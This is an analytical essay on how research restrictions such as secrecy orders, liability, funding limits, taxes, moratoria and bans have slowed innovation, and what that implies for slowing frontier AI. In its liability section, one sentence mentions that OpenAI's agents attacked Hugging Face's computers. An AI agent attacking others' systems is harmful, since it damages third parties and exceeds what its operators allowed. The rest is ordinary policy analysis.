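Some companies stayed away from the affected fields long after the war. Gross compared companies by what share of their wartime patent applications in a field were placed under secrecy orders, controlling for their prewar patenting. He estimates that a company with half its applications under secrecy orders was about 11 percentage points less likely to patent in that field between 1946 and 1950 than a company with a tenth of its applications under such orders. The difference was still about 10 points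 between 1956 and 1960.

The effect came mainly from small companies and from those without government research contracts. Contractors showed no clear change, perhaps because they had a customer for their secret work.

A company that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and held its inventions as trade secrets to avoid another order. Gross thinks a real cut in research is more likely. The argument, which is sensible but indirect, is that large companies reacted less than small ones, even though they can rely on trade secrets more easily.

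Nearly all the orders ended at the same time, which let Gross study their effect on other inventors. An application ordered secret in 1940 took about two and a half years longer than usual to become a patent, while one from 1945 took hardly any longer. Among companies and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for field and filing year. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work.

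This doesn't show that whole fields fell behind. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross accepts that the effect on total invention may have been limited. He had no similar unaffected fields to compare them with. The orders also covered the same technologies that the government was funding heavily for the war, so military money may have hidden some of the damage.

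### How quickly research recovered

A secrecy order was stricter than the materials shortage but covered less. It took away nearly every customer for one invention, while a competitor without an order could keep working in the same field. Even in radar, almost four in ten patent applications received no order in the peak year. The shortage affected every new permanent implant that needed the missing materials, including devices nobody had thought of yet.

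Secrecy was also easier to undo than the shortage. The inventions already existed, so the government could release thousands of them in a day. The implant makers had no similar stock of finished work, because the shortage had kept them from doing much of it.

However, secrecy changed some companies' research for at least 15 years. Gross suggests that companies which had hired staff and built laboratories for other work found it expensive to switch back. Companies also still risked another secrecy order, because in 1951 Congress extended the Patent Office's power to issue such orders into peacetime.

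When a government uses secrecy to slow a technology, inventions can pile up while the secrecy lasts, creating an overhang. Officials could also let military contractors share secret inventions with their suppliers, so some of the work continued in secret. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos had the same weakness. Cutting off a necessary input does more to prevent the work itself, but whoever cuts it off has less control over when the field recovers.

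### Whether the best projects survive

Clancy finds conflicting evidence on whether companies give up mainly their weakest projects. In the study of generic drugs, research on the first compounds of their kind fell almost as much as other research. Galasso and Luo divided implant patents into five equal groups by how often they were later cited. Patenting fell most in the two least-cited groups, by about 0.10 patents a year in each subclass. But it fell by 0.08 in the most-cited group, twice as much as in the group just below it.

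Companies can't reliably tell in advance which projects will become breakthroughs. Galasso and Luo suggest that higher development costs led companies to avoid risky projects, some of which would have done very well. Patents in the middle of the range may have declined less because more of them covered ways to make devices safer.

The secrecy study suggests the opposite. Gross found that longer secrecy made a patent less likely to receive one or two citations, but he found no effect on its chance of receiving many. New words from patents that stayed secret longer were less likely to appear in ten later patents, but he found no clear effect on their chance of appearing in 50. But fewer than 100 of the new words came from secret patents, so he could easily have missed an effect on the most widely used ones.

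These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The drug and implant studies counted the projects that companies took on, while Gross tracked how widely others used inventions that already existed. Important inventions can still find users when they appear three years late, but a policy that stops research could keep them from being made at all. The implant study is therefore the better guide to such a policy, and it gives no reason to assume that the best projects would survive.

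### Liability as a brake on AI

Galasso and Luo say something similar to the implant case could happen in AI, because the harms are hard to predict and many start-ups would go bankrupt if they had to pay for them. But liability doesn't usually slow innovation. Viscusi and Moore found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s spent more on research. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell when US states made it harder to sue doctors. A doctor who might face a lawsuit has more reason to want a safer device. Stricter liability could likewise lead AI developers to do more research on safety and reliability without slowing down overall.

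An AI developer could end up in DuPont's position. Suppose a start-up uses a developer's model to give medical advice, harms its patients and goes bankrupt, and the patients sue the developer. If the developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, including $1 billion from medical start-ups, but expects $2 billion in claims from the start-ups' patients, it will probably stop selling to those start-ups. It would lose only 2 per cent of its revenue and have almost as much reason as before to train its next model, while the start-ups would have to find another supplier or close. Liability for particular uses would therefore slow those uses more than it would slow the development of frontier models.

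A law could instead make developers pay for very large harms, whatever the model was used for. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $200 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. A government could require it to insure against the full amount, but insurers might refuse, as DuPont refused to supply implant makers. If developers were not allowed to train such a model without insurance, that refusal would have the same effect as a ban.

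Like a sales tax, product liability would have little effect on a model that a developer keeps for its own research. If that model attacked another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's, the victim could try to sue for negligence.

Two recent bills would move the law in different directions. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue under federal product liability law when an AI system harms them. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers published certain information about their models. Like the 1998 Act on implants, it would protect the supplier and leave more of the responsibility with the user.

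The European Union has withdrawn a proposal on AI liability, but its revised product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, a company that makes a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. An American developer worried about such claims could stop supplying European makers of medical software and continue training its models at home.

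## Who escapes: leading organisations, other countries and successful lobbying

After 2001, stem cell scientists at Harvard faced the same limit on federal money as those at much poorer universities, but Harvard could find donors. Most of the American policies affected organisations unequally. Those with money, foreign partners or bargaining power found ways to continue, and many of the others gave up. Clancy concludes that such policies reduce research mainly by driving out weaker performers and hardly slow the leaders.

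If he is right, average effects are a poor guide for AI, because a few companies determine when a new capability first appears. A policy could close dozens of smaller laboratories and leave that date almost unchanged.

### Leaders and the rest

The table compares groups within each study. The stem cell figures come from Furman and colleagues and the implant figures from Galasso and Luo. The entries for generic drugs and secrecy orders come from Clancy's account of the studies by Branstetter's team and by Gross.

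| Policy or event | Less affected | More affected |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on stem cell money | Top 25 US universities: down 33% on average, then an almost full recovery | Other US institutions: down 46% on average, with only a partial recovery by 2007 |
| Limit on stem cell money | Papers by American and foreign authors together: down in 2001 only | Papers by American authors alone: a larger and longer fall |
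| Shortage of implant materials | Six largest patent holders: a smaller fall than the rest | All size groups: down between 18% and 38% |
| Shortage of implant materials | Foreign companies: little change | American companies: a clear fall |
| Competition from generic drugs | Companies in the top quarter for recent launches: no detectable fall | Typical company: a sharp fall |
| Wartime secrecy orders | Large, established companies: no detectable effect after the war | New companies and those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940: less patenting after the war |

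Clancy's conclusion fits the last two cases well but the first two only partly. The top universities still lost a third of their expected stem cell research on average, but they recovered sooner. Their output fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned nearly to the expected level, while other institutions fell behind in 2001 and had not caught up six years later.

In implants, the fall was statistically significant in every size group. Only the six largest patent holders, with about 5 per cent of the patents, did noticeably better than the rest. Galasso and Luo found the same tendency when they measured size by patents from before the shortage. They had first used patents filed between 1985 and 1995, which could have produced the result by making companies that kept inventing through the shortage more likely to count as large.

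The cases probably differ because the policies took away different things. Rich universities could replace federal money within a few years, but even a rich device maker had trouble replacing a polymer that nobody would sell to it.

### How leaders kept going

Harvard founded its Stem Cell Institute in 2004. By 2006 donors had given it about $50 million, and in 2009 it paid out $15.6 million for research, some of it from a five-year, $25 million grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Several professors ran separate laboratories for their embryonic stem cell work to comply with the federal rules. Furman and colleagues point out that these arrangements took years and may be possible only at a few institutions and in fairly small fields. *Rationalizing Science*, a study of research funders, notes that charities became more important in stem cell research because public money was limited.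 California's voters approved Proposition 71, a state programme to pay for the research (Russo, 2005, *Follow the Money*).

Frontier AI needs far more money than stem cell research did, but its leading developers already raise that money privately, so losing a federal grant would hardly affect them.

Large implant makers could meet the suppliers' demands for insurance and legal protection more easily than small ones. They also had the engineers to redesign a device around a different material. Some bought from foreign suppliers that had few assets or sales in the United States and so had less to fear from American courts. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in the implant patents that the British, French and German patent offices granted to applicants from outside the United States.

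Foreign partners helped the stem cell scientists too, because some of them worked in countries with looser rules and more public money.

The 2022 tax rule affected companies unequally for a similar reason. According to SIEPR, it hit purely domestic companies particularly hard and had less effect on American multinationals that did research overseas.

The leading drug companies may have had better projects. A company with several recent launches in one type of treatment knows the field, so its next drug has a better chance of success. If a typical company expects to earn $110 million from a project that costs $100 million, a 20 per cent cut in earnings leaves it with $88 million, and it drops the project. A leading company that expects $150 million from the same spending still earns $120 million after the cut, so it continues.

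### What concentration does to the frontier

Suppose the leaders in a field publish 60 of its 100 papers a year and smaller laboratories publish the other 40. If a policy cuts the leaders' output by 10 per cent and the smaller laboratories' by half, the field publishes 74 papers, 26 per cent fewer, and the leaders' share rises from 60 to 73 per cent.

If all the important discoveries come from the leaders, progress has slowed by 10 per cent. Ten years' work then takes 11.1 years, rather than the 13.5 that the fall in total output would suggest. It is also possible to underestimate the slowdown, since smaller laboratories sometimes produce ideas that leaders later develop, and those ideas would stop coming.

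If there were fewer developers, a regulator could watch them more easily, and a joint pause would require fewer of them to agree. But the remaining developers would hold more power, and fewer outside experts could check their claims about their own models.

Many proposals to slow AI, like the 2023 pause letter, don't restrict smaller developers. Under such a rule, the leaders stop at the limit and the others catch up, which makes the field less concentrated. So the historical pattern need not hold for a rule that applies only at the frontier. Money still helps a leader look for loopholes, but it doesn't help much if the rule bans the work outright and is enforced.

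Lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices provide some evidence of what happens when a burden falls directly on leading companies. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) found that the companies sued became less likely to launch new products, as did other companies selling the same kinds of device. They found no such decline in other kinds of device and no slowdown in patenting. The leaders kept inventing while launching less, and an AI developer can likewise hold back a finished model while it works on new ones. To slow the frontier, a rule aimed at leaders would therefore have to restrict development as well as release.

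### Moving the work elsewhere

Research can also leave a country. Many countries kept investing public money in embryonic stem cells while the United States held back. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* describes the debate that followed over whether American science would fall behind China, Israel, South Korea and Singapore. But moving is hard for scientists. Germany's rules were among the strictest in Europe, and Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell scientist, was still in Bonn when he told Russo that he thought about leaving every day.

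Corporate taxes offer evidence on a larger scale. A higher tax makes innovation less profitable in one place and leaves profits elsewhere unchanged. Mulligan and colleagues review several studies of how inventors and companies respond:

- Akcigit and co-authors found that when the corporate tax rate rises by 1 per cent, inventors who work for companies produce 0.49 fewer patents each. These inventors also move to places with lower taxes.
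- Moretti and Wilson found that American states with lower corporate taxes attract highly paid scientists.
- Mukherjee and co-authors found that after a state raised its corporate tax, research spending fell by 4.3 per cent and launches of new products by 5.1 per cent.
- Dudar and Voget compared countries. When the United States raises its tax rate by 1 per cent, they estimate, it loses 0.6 per cent of its patents and other countries gain 0.16 to 0.39 per cent.

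Data from one state alone don't show whether a project has moved to a neighbouring state or been abandoned. Dudar and Voget's estimates are more useful because they cover both the United States and other countries. If the United States starts with 1,000 patents and the other countries have 1,000 between them, the United States loses six and the others gain between 1.6 and 3.9, so roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the loss reappears abroad. If the other countries start with 1,500 between them, the range is 40 to 98 per cent.

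A patent is also easier to move than a laboratory. Many European countries tax income from patents at a special low rate. In a survey of tax directors at biotechnology companies, a fifth of respondents said that such schemes had led them to move patents abroad, but only 7 per cent had moved manufacturing. Some of the measured relocation may therefore be of patents alone, while the scientists stayed where they were.

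In the summary of their review, Mulligan and colleagues write that general tax cuts draw innovation from other places without changing the world total. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and call the global effects "unclear". This caution seems right, because the studies show that much of the work moves, but not that all of it does.

The effect on a slowdown is easy to work out. Suppose two countries each run 50 research projects in the same field. One of them passes a law that reduces its research by 10 per cent, to 45 projects. Three of the five lost projects move to the other country, which now has 53. The world total has fallen from 100 projects to 98, or 2 per cent. In general,

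$$\text{global fall} = s \times d \times (1-m),$$

where $s$ is the country's share of the world's research, $d$ is the fall at home and $m$ is the share of the lost work that moves abroad. Here that gives $0.5 \times 10\% \times 0.4 = 2\%$. A country with only a fifth of the world's research would achieve the same 2 per cent even if nothing moved.

An economist who used the second country as the comparison group would find 45 projects in the first country and 53 in the second, and would report a fall of 15 per cent. Relocation reduces the policy's real effect but increases the effect that such a study measures.

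The country where most frontier AI developers work would start with a high value of $s$. The value of $m$ is much harder to guess. A company can't move a working data centre, but it can build the next one abroad and offer its researchers jobs there. The tax studies mostly cover modest differences in rates, which give a company a reason to move when moving is convenient. A ban on its main line of work would be a far stronger reason, though the company would still need a country willing to take it.

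### Why research restrictions are hard to keep

Some organisations try to get the policy repealed instead of adapting or leaving. Clancy suspects that this is why governments so rarely slow innovation on purpose. The costs fall on a few research organisations, while the benefits to each citizen are small. Suppose a rule costs ten companies $1 billion each and is worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public gains $15 billion and the companies lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting it, while nobody will spend much time defending a $50 benefit.

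The implant makers' campaign mostly supports him. At a congressional hearing in 1994, the president of one manufacturer, Meadox Medicals, asked how her company could set materials aside for research when surgeons needed its products to save lives that day. An executive from Medtronic, a much larger company, warned of "inexorable declines in medical device innovation". Relief still took years. According to Galasso and Luo, Senate opponents blocked reform bills in September 1992 and June 1994 by refusing to end debate. Both houses passed a broad product liability bill in March 1996, and President Clinton vetoed it that May.

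The industry succeeded in 1998, once it asked for a narrower law. Over the next 18 years, defendants tested the new law in five cases, and the supplier won every time. Patients who needed pacemakers and heart valves also wanted the shortage to end, an advantage for the industry that Clancy's argument leaves out.

Hardly anyone had wanted the 2022 tax rule to take effect, so it should have been easier to remove, but it lasted three tax years. According to SIEPR, the House of Representatives did not vote for repeal until January 2024, and the Senate rejected the bill that July. Congress finally repealed the rule in 2025 as part of a much larger tax law.

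The companies eventually won repeal. It was delayed because it reduced tax revenue, at least on paper, and was only one item in a bill that also dealt with other matters. Support for making research more expensive had little to do with the delay, so a policy can survive for a while just because Congress is slow.

The stem cell limit fits Clancy's argument poorly. He notes that the government did not tighten it in 2004, after laboratories had found ways round it. But the government did not loosen it either. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) dates the limit's repeal to 9 March 2009, more than seven and a half years after it began. By then Obama had replaced Bush as president.

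The researchers had plenty of support in those years. Congress twice passed bills to overturn the limit, and Bush vetoed both, according to *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. In November 2006, Missouri's voters approved a state constitutional amendment protecting the research. Stem cells were a prominent issue in six Senate races that year, and the candidate who favoured the research won each one, according to *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted*. The limit survived because the president supported it and many of its other supporters believed that the research killed human beings, which gave them a stronger motive than a benefit worth $50 would have.

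Clancy also suggests that one reason these policies don't work better may be that stronger ones would provoke stronger opposition. If so, economists have mostly been able to study policies weak enough to survive. Their results would then understate how much a strict policy could affect research, and anyone who relied on them alone could overlook how hard such a policy is to keep in place.

### Whether public concern about AI changes the balance

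Polls in 2023 found that Americans preferred a slowdown in AI, but Congress did not impose one. Clancy's argument would predict this, since people with a mild preference have little reason to organise, even when most others share it. In the stem cell case, a committed minority with the president's support did better than a majority. Concern about AI could become as strong as that minority's if many people came to see the technology as a threat to their own lives. An accident with identifiable victims might have a similar effect.

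AI companies' position is less predictable than Clancy's argument implies. The implant makers all wanted their shortage to end, whereas Amodei and many employees of the leading AI developers have asked for a slower pace, at least if their rivals slow down too. That could weaken the usual opposition. But customers who depend on AI products may object to losing them, as patients did with implants, and developers that expect to catch up have little reason to accept a rule that stops them from doing so.

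The leading companies may also support a rule that doesn't slow them. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue loses 0.2 per cent of it, while a start-up with $80 million can't pay. The larger company could sincerely favour the rule on safety grounds and still extend its lead over competitors.

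## Moratoria and bans on whole lines of research

A moratorium or ban is meant to stop everyone in a field, whereas taxes and funding limits leave each laboratory or company to decide whether to continue. Supporters and opponents of an AI pause both cite earlier attempts. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists nuclear energy, human cloning and early recombinant DNA research among the valuable technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may accept research prohibitions voluntarily. Sceptics can point to the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them.

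### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

The recombinant DNA moratorium grew out of a single planned experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, wanted to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As Yi recounts, another scientist warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Mertz gave up the experiment. By 1973 researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had greatly simplified the technique and used it to copy frog genes in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published their letter asking scientists to hold off on two types of experiment.

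The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both describe it as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that nobody reported a violation. The claim is still believable, because the wait was short and scientists knew that a conference would soon reconsider the moratorium.

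At Asilomar, the scientists replaced the moratorium with safety rules that let most experiments resume but still banned a few, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976, but these did not bind privately funded research.

Compliance then got worse. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher copied rat insulin genes using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After his colleagues noticed the breach, the laboratory kept working with the copies for a time before destroying them. An observer who spent three months in a neighbouring laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

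By then several groups were racing to make human insulin. Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to use a maximum-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech, which one of the UCSF scientists had co-founded, avoided the rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals, because the guidelines covered natural genes. It succeeded in September 1978, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines a few months later.

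The moratorium therefore delayed a few kinds of experiment by seven months, and the rules that followed delayed some of them for longer. Useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, but Berg attributes this to unexpected technical difficulties. The feared dangers have not appeared in hundreds of millions of experiments since, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

Asilomar is a weaker precedent for AI than it may seem, because in 1974 there was no gene-splicing industry to stop. Even so, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, halfway through the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. Berg doubted that a similar conference could settle disputes involving economic self-interest. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, makes the same point about AI companies,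 arguing that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may.

### Experiments on dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin found ways to make bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year so that governments could finish reviewing their rules.

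The US government began its own pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

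Officials relied largely on what scientists told them about their own plans, and scientists can't always predict what a modified virus will do. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group, whether the pause covered its planned work on hybrid bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the NIH agreed on condition that the group stop work and report the result if any hybrid grew much better than the original virus. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly. EcoHealth denied this.

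The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such projects. Reviewers approved two of the disputed flu projects the following year, so some experiments waited about four years. But 11 projects are too few to show how much the whole field slowed, and other research on the same viruses continued. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until his officials had written a stricter policy.

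### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone humans and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. Congress never banned human cloning nationally, but Britain did in 2001, and so have many other countries. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning.

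Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep, there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a child. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have done so in 2002 but never offered proof. Governments don't search for violations, but a scientist who wanted fame for creating the first human clone would have to admit to creating it.

*Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, points out that scientists approached this technology much as they had recombinant DNA, with informal talks, a published call for a ban and then a conference. These efforts didn't stop He Jiankui, who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

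The bans on cloning children have held, but much of the research has gone ahead. American scientists made cloned human embryos for stem cell research in 2013, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The risks are also a strong deterrent. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the monkey team transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy births. Few doctors would accept such odds with human mothers and children, so the bans have not yet been seriously tested, and it is hard to tell how much of the restraint is due to the law.

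### Nuclear power

Nuclear power stalled in the United States even though the government never banned it. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share levelled off at about 20 per cent in the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013 nobody in the United States began building a reactor that later went into service.

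AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, reports that safety regulation made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. With most technologies, the cost falls by a fairly constant share each time the total amount built doubles. If that share is 20 per cent, three doublings cut the cost by about half. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. After that, high costs led builders to put up fewer plants and try fewer new designs. This gave them less chance to learn how to build cheaply and safely, which helped to keep costs high.

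Regulation was not the only cause. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. France faced the same oil crisis and built dozens of reactors, but its government owned the electricity company, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either.

The American rules were easy to enforce, because a company can't hide a nuclear power station and needs a licence to run it. They also seem to have slowed the technology abroad. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, is based on one that an American laboratory ran in the 1960s. The slowdown may now be ending, partly because of AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that the owner plans to restart.

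AI Impacts is very uncertain whether limits on selling AI would slow its development in the same way. Reactor builders learn mostly by building reactors for customers, whereas AI developers can learn a great deal by using their models internally, as Anthropic does. Limits on sales would therefore probably slow AI developers less.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required him to. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the treaty, which states made, with the conference, which individual scientists organised.

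The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing the treaty but before it took effect, the Soviet government set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

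The United States stopped developing biological weapons, but the Soviet Union expanded its work despite the ban and used the new genetic techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said that his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. The United States gained little trust from its restraint because the Soviet Union couldn't verify it.

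The treaty may still have been worthwhile. No government today admits to having biological weapons, and a country that wants them has to work in secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and test weapons. But for 17 years the treaty did not stop one of the two strongest military powers from doing what it banned.

### Other technologies that societies left alone

Besides nuclear power, AI Impacts studied two technologies that societies had hardly pursued. The first was geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion. Yet climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any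 particles, but suspended the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

Opponents say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but they also oppose experiments that might show whether it is. But the taboo on this research can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

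AI Impacts' other case was human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. It also notes that regulators tend to refuse approval because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful.

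Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, has collected many more examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He writes that governments considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

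Some of Maas's examples are doubtful. He attributes the electric car's decline in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the short range of early batteries is a simpler explanation. He has said that his full list contains about 160 candidates and that many need much more analysis.

### Whether anyone gave up much

AI may be harder to restrain than these technologies because the people who held back often had little to lose. Few parents wanted a cloned child, and generals doubted that biological weapons would be reliable. Grace acknowledges that the weapons on her list may not have been useful, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. A technology might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to society, but much of that would not go to its developer. A vaccine maker, for example, could not charge for all the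 lives it saved by finishing a month earlier.

Maas replies that people tend to misread history. When a government abandons a technology, they later assume that it would never have worked, even if officials gave it up because of a treaty, public pressure or fear of an accident. He accepts that governments did abandon some technologies because they cost too much or seemed impossible.

Geoengineering supports his reply. Even at AI Impacts' lowest estimate of the benefit and highest estimate of the cost, a country that received only 1 per cent of the benefit would gain $10 billion a year, enough to cover the whole cost. Several countries could therefore profit from acting alone, but none has done so. One reason is that the damage from warming is still fairly low, but that can't explain why even research has been so limited, since it would have to come before deployment.

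The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are further evidence that governments sometimes give up large military advantages. But several governments, such as South Korea's and Taiwan's, did so under pressure from the United States, which protected them and kept its own weapons. If smaller countries gave up advanced AI while the leaders continued, the most advanced AI would improve about as fast as before.

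The Soviet programme is evidence on both sides. Biological weapons were not worthless, since at least one government thought them worth an enormous effort, but that government broke the ban when it saw a large military gain in them.

None of the technologies that societies left alone was already earning a few companies tens of billions of dollars a year. AI Impacts expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than companies could with nuclear power or geoengineering. These cases are therefore a weak guide to whether societies can refuse a technology that is already profitable, though the objection doesn't refute the claim that they can refuse a valuable one.

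### Choosing cases by how they ended

The case studies also can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone had a strong reason to pursue a technology and did not. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint can happen, but it leaves out the attempts at restraint that failed.

We can't work out how often restraint succeeds from Maas's list of 160 candidate cases, because it doesn't give the total number of attempts. Even if all 160 prove to be real cases of restraint, the success rate would be 80 per cent if people had tried to hold back 200 technologies, but only 8 per cent if they had tried to hold back 2,000.

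Leaving out cases where restraint failed also makes it hard to identify what causes restraint. Public dislike of nine in ten restrained technologies, for example, would be evidence that dislike contributed to restraint only if the public disliked a smaller share of the technologies that went ahead.

Maas describes a bias in the opposite direction. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, while a technology that nobody built leaves few records, so restraint may be more common than it seems. Nobody knows which bias is larger. A better study would list the calls for restraint made in, say, the 1970s, regardless of how they turned out, and trace what happened to each.

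Even a perfect list of cases would not show how much a ban delayed a technology, because most of the cases have no comparison group. Furman and colleagues could compare stem cell papers with papers on RNA interference, but we can't observe how human cloning would have developed after Dolly if nobody had objected to it. The case studies can therefore show that an outcome is possible, but they can't provide effect sizes like those from the drug and tax studies.

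### What the lasting cases have in common

Three of these cases have lasted for decades: the bans on reproductive cloning, the slow growth of American nuclear power, and the American decision to give up biological weapons. With so few cases, any list of shared conditions is tentative.

| Condition | In the lasting cases | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few organisations can do the work | Fertility and cloning specialists, reactor builders, governments | Met: only a few companies are at the frontier |
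| Another technology meets the same need | Fertility treatment, coal and gas, nuclear weapons | Partly met: existing models and specialised systems can do some of the work |
| The public strongly dislikes the technology | Broad disgust at cloning and germ weapons, fear of reactors | Partly met: many people are worried, but many also use AI every day |
| Breaking the rule brings little profit | Few customers for a clone, no income from an unlicensed reactor | Not met: a more capable model could be worth a fortune |
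| The decision lies with someone who doesn't profit from the work | Lawmakers, regulators, a president | Mostly not met: developers usually decide when to train a model |

Maas similarly finds that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it could earn anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These features are weak or missing in AI, where developers can sell each model while developing the next.

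Visibility helped in the nuclear case, but AI development is only partly visible. Inspectors can see a large data centre, but AI Impacts warns that they may struggle to tell whether its computers are training an AI model or updating a search engine. The Soviet biological weapons programme benefited from a similar ambiguity, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

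AI would also need stricter compliance than most of these technologies did. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number removes about half the danger. AI Impacts argues that if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a ban as effective as the American restraint on nuclear power would not be enough. The standard is lower for a shorter delay, because a ban that holds for only a few years could still give researchers time to make the technology safer.

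## Limiting computing power, and what AI progress does in response

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to see and count. Advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, and developers install them by the hundred thousand in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. A government can cap the size of training runs, block the sale of chips or refuse to connect a data centre to the grid. How much this would slow AI depends on how much of its progress comes from computing power, and on whether progress from other sources can continue without it.

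### Where progress comes from

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by making better use of the compute it has. Effective compute combines the two:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{efficiency}.$$

Getting the same result with a third of the compute is equivalent to having three times as many chips. Efficiency rises when researchers find better algorithms or prepare better training data. Most people call these gains algorithmic progress, but *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that better data may account for most of them.

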